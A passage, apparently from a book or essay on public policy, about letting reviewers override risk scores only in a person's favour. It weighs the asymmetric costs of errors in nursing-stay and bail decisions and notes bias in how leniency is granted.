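An agency can keep much of the benefit of a rule and still allow exceptions, for example by letting reviewers depart from a score only in the person's favor. The reviewer in the earlier broken-leg example did more harm than good because a mistaken override counted as much as a mistaken prediction. In the nursing example, the reviewer who wrongly extended 100 stays was still worth having, because each wrongful stop she prevented mattered nine times as much as a wrongful extension. This reasoning does not carry over directly to bail, where releasing the wrong person can lead to another victim.

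A rule that permits only leniency can still be biased if judges show leniency more readily to some groups than to others, as the Virginia data suggest they do. An agency therefore has to compare which people with the same relevant fact receive exceptions. It can also limit which kinds of facts justify an exception. For example, a bail court that distrusts its magistrates' hunches could let them override a score only for something a clerk can verify, such as a jail record showing that the defendant missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.
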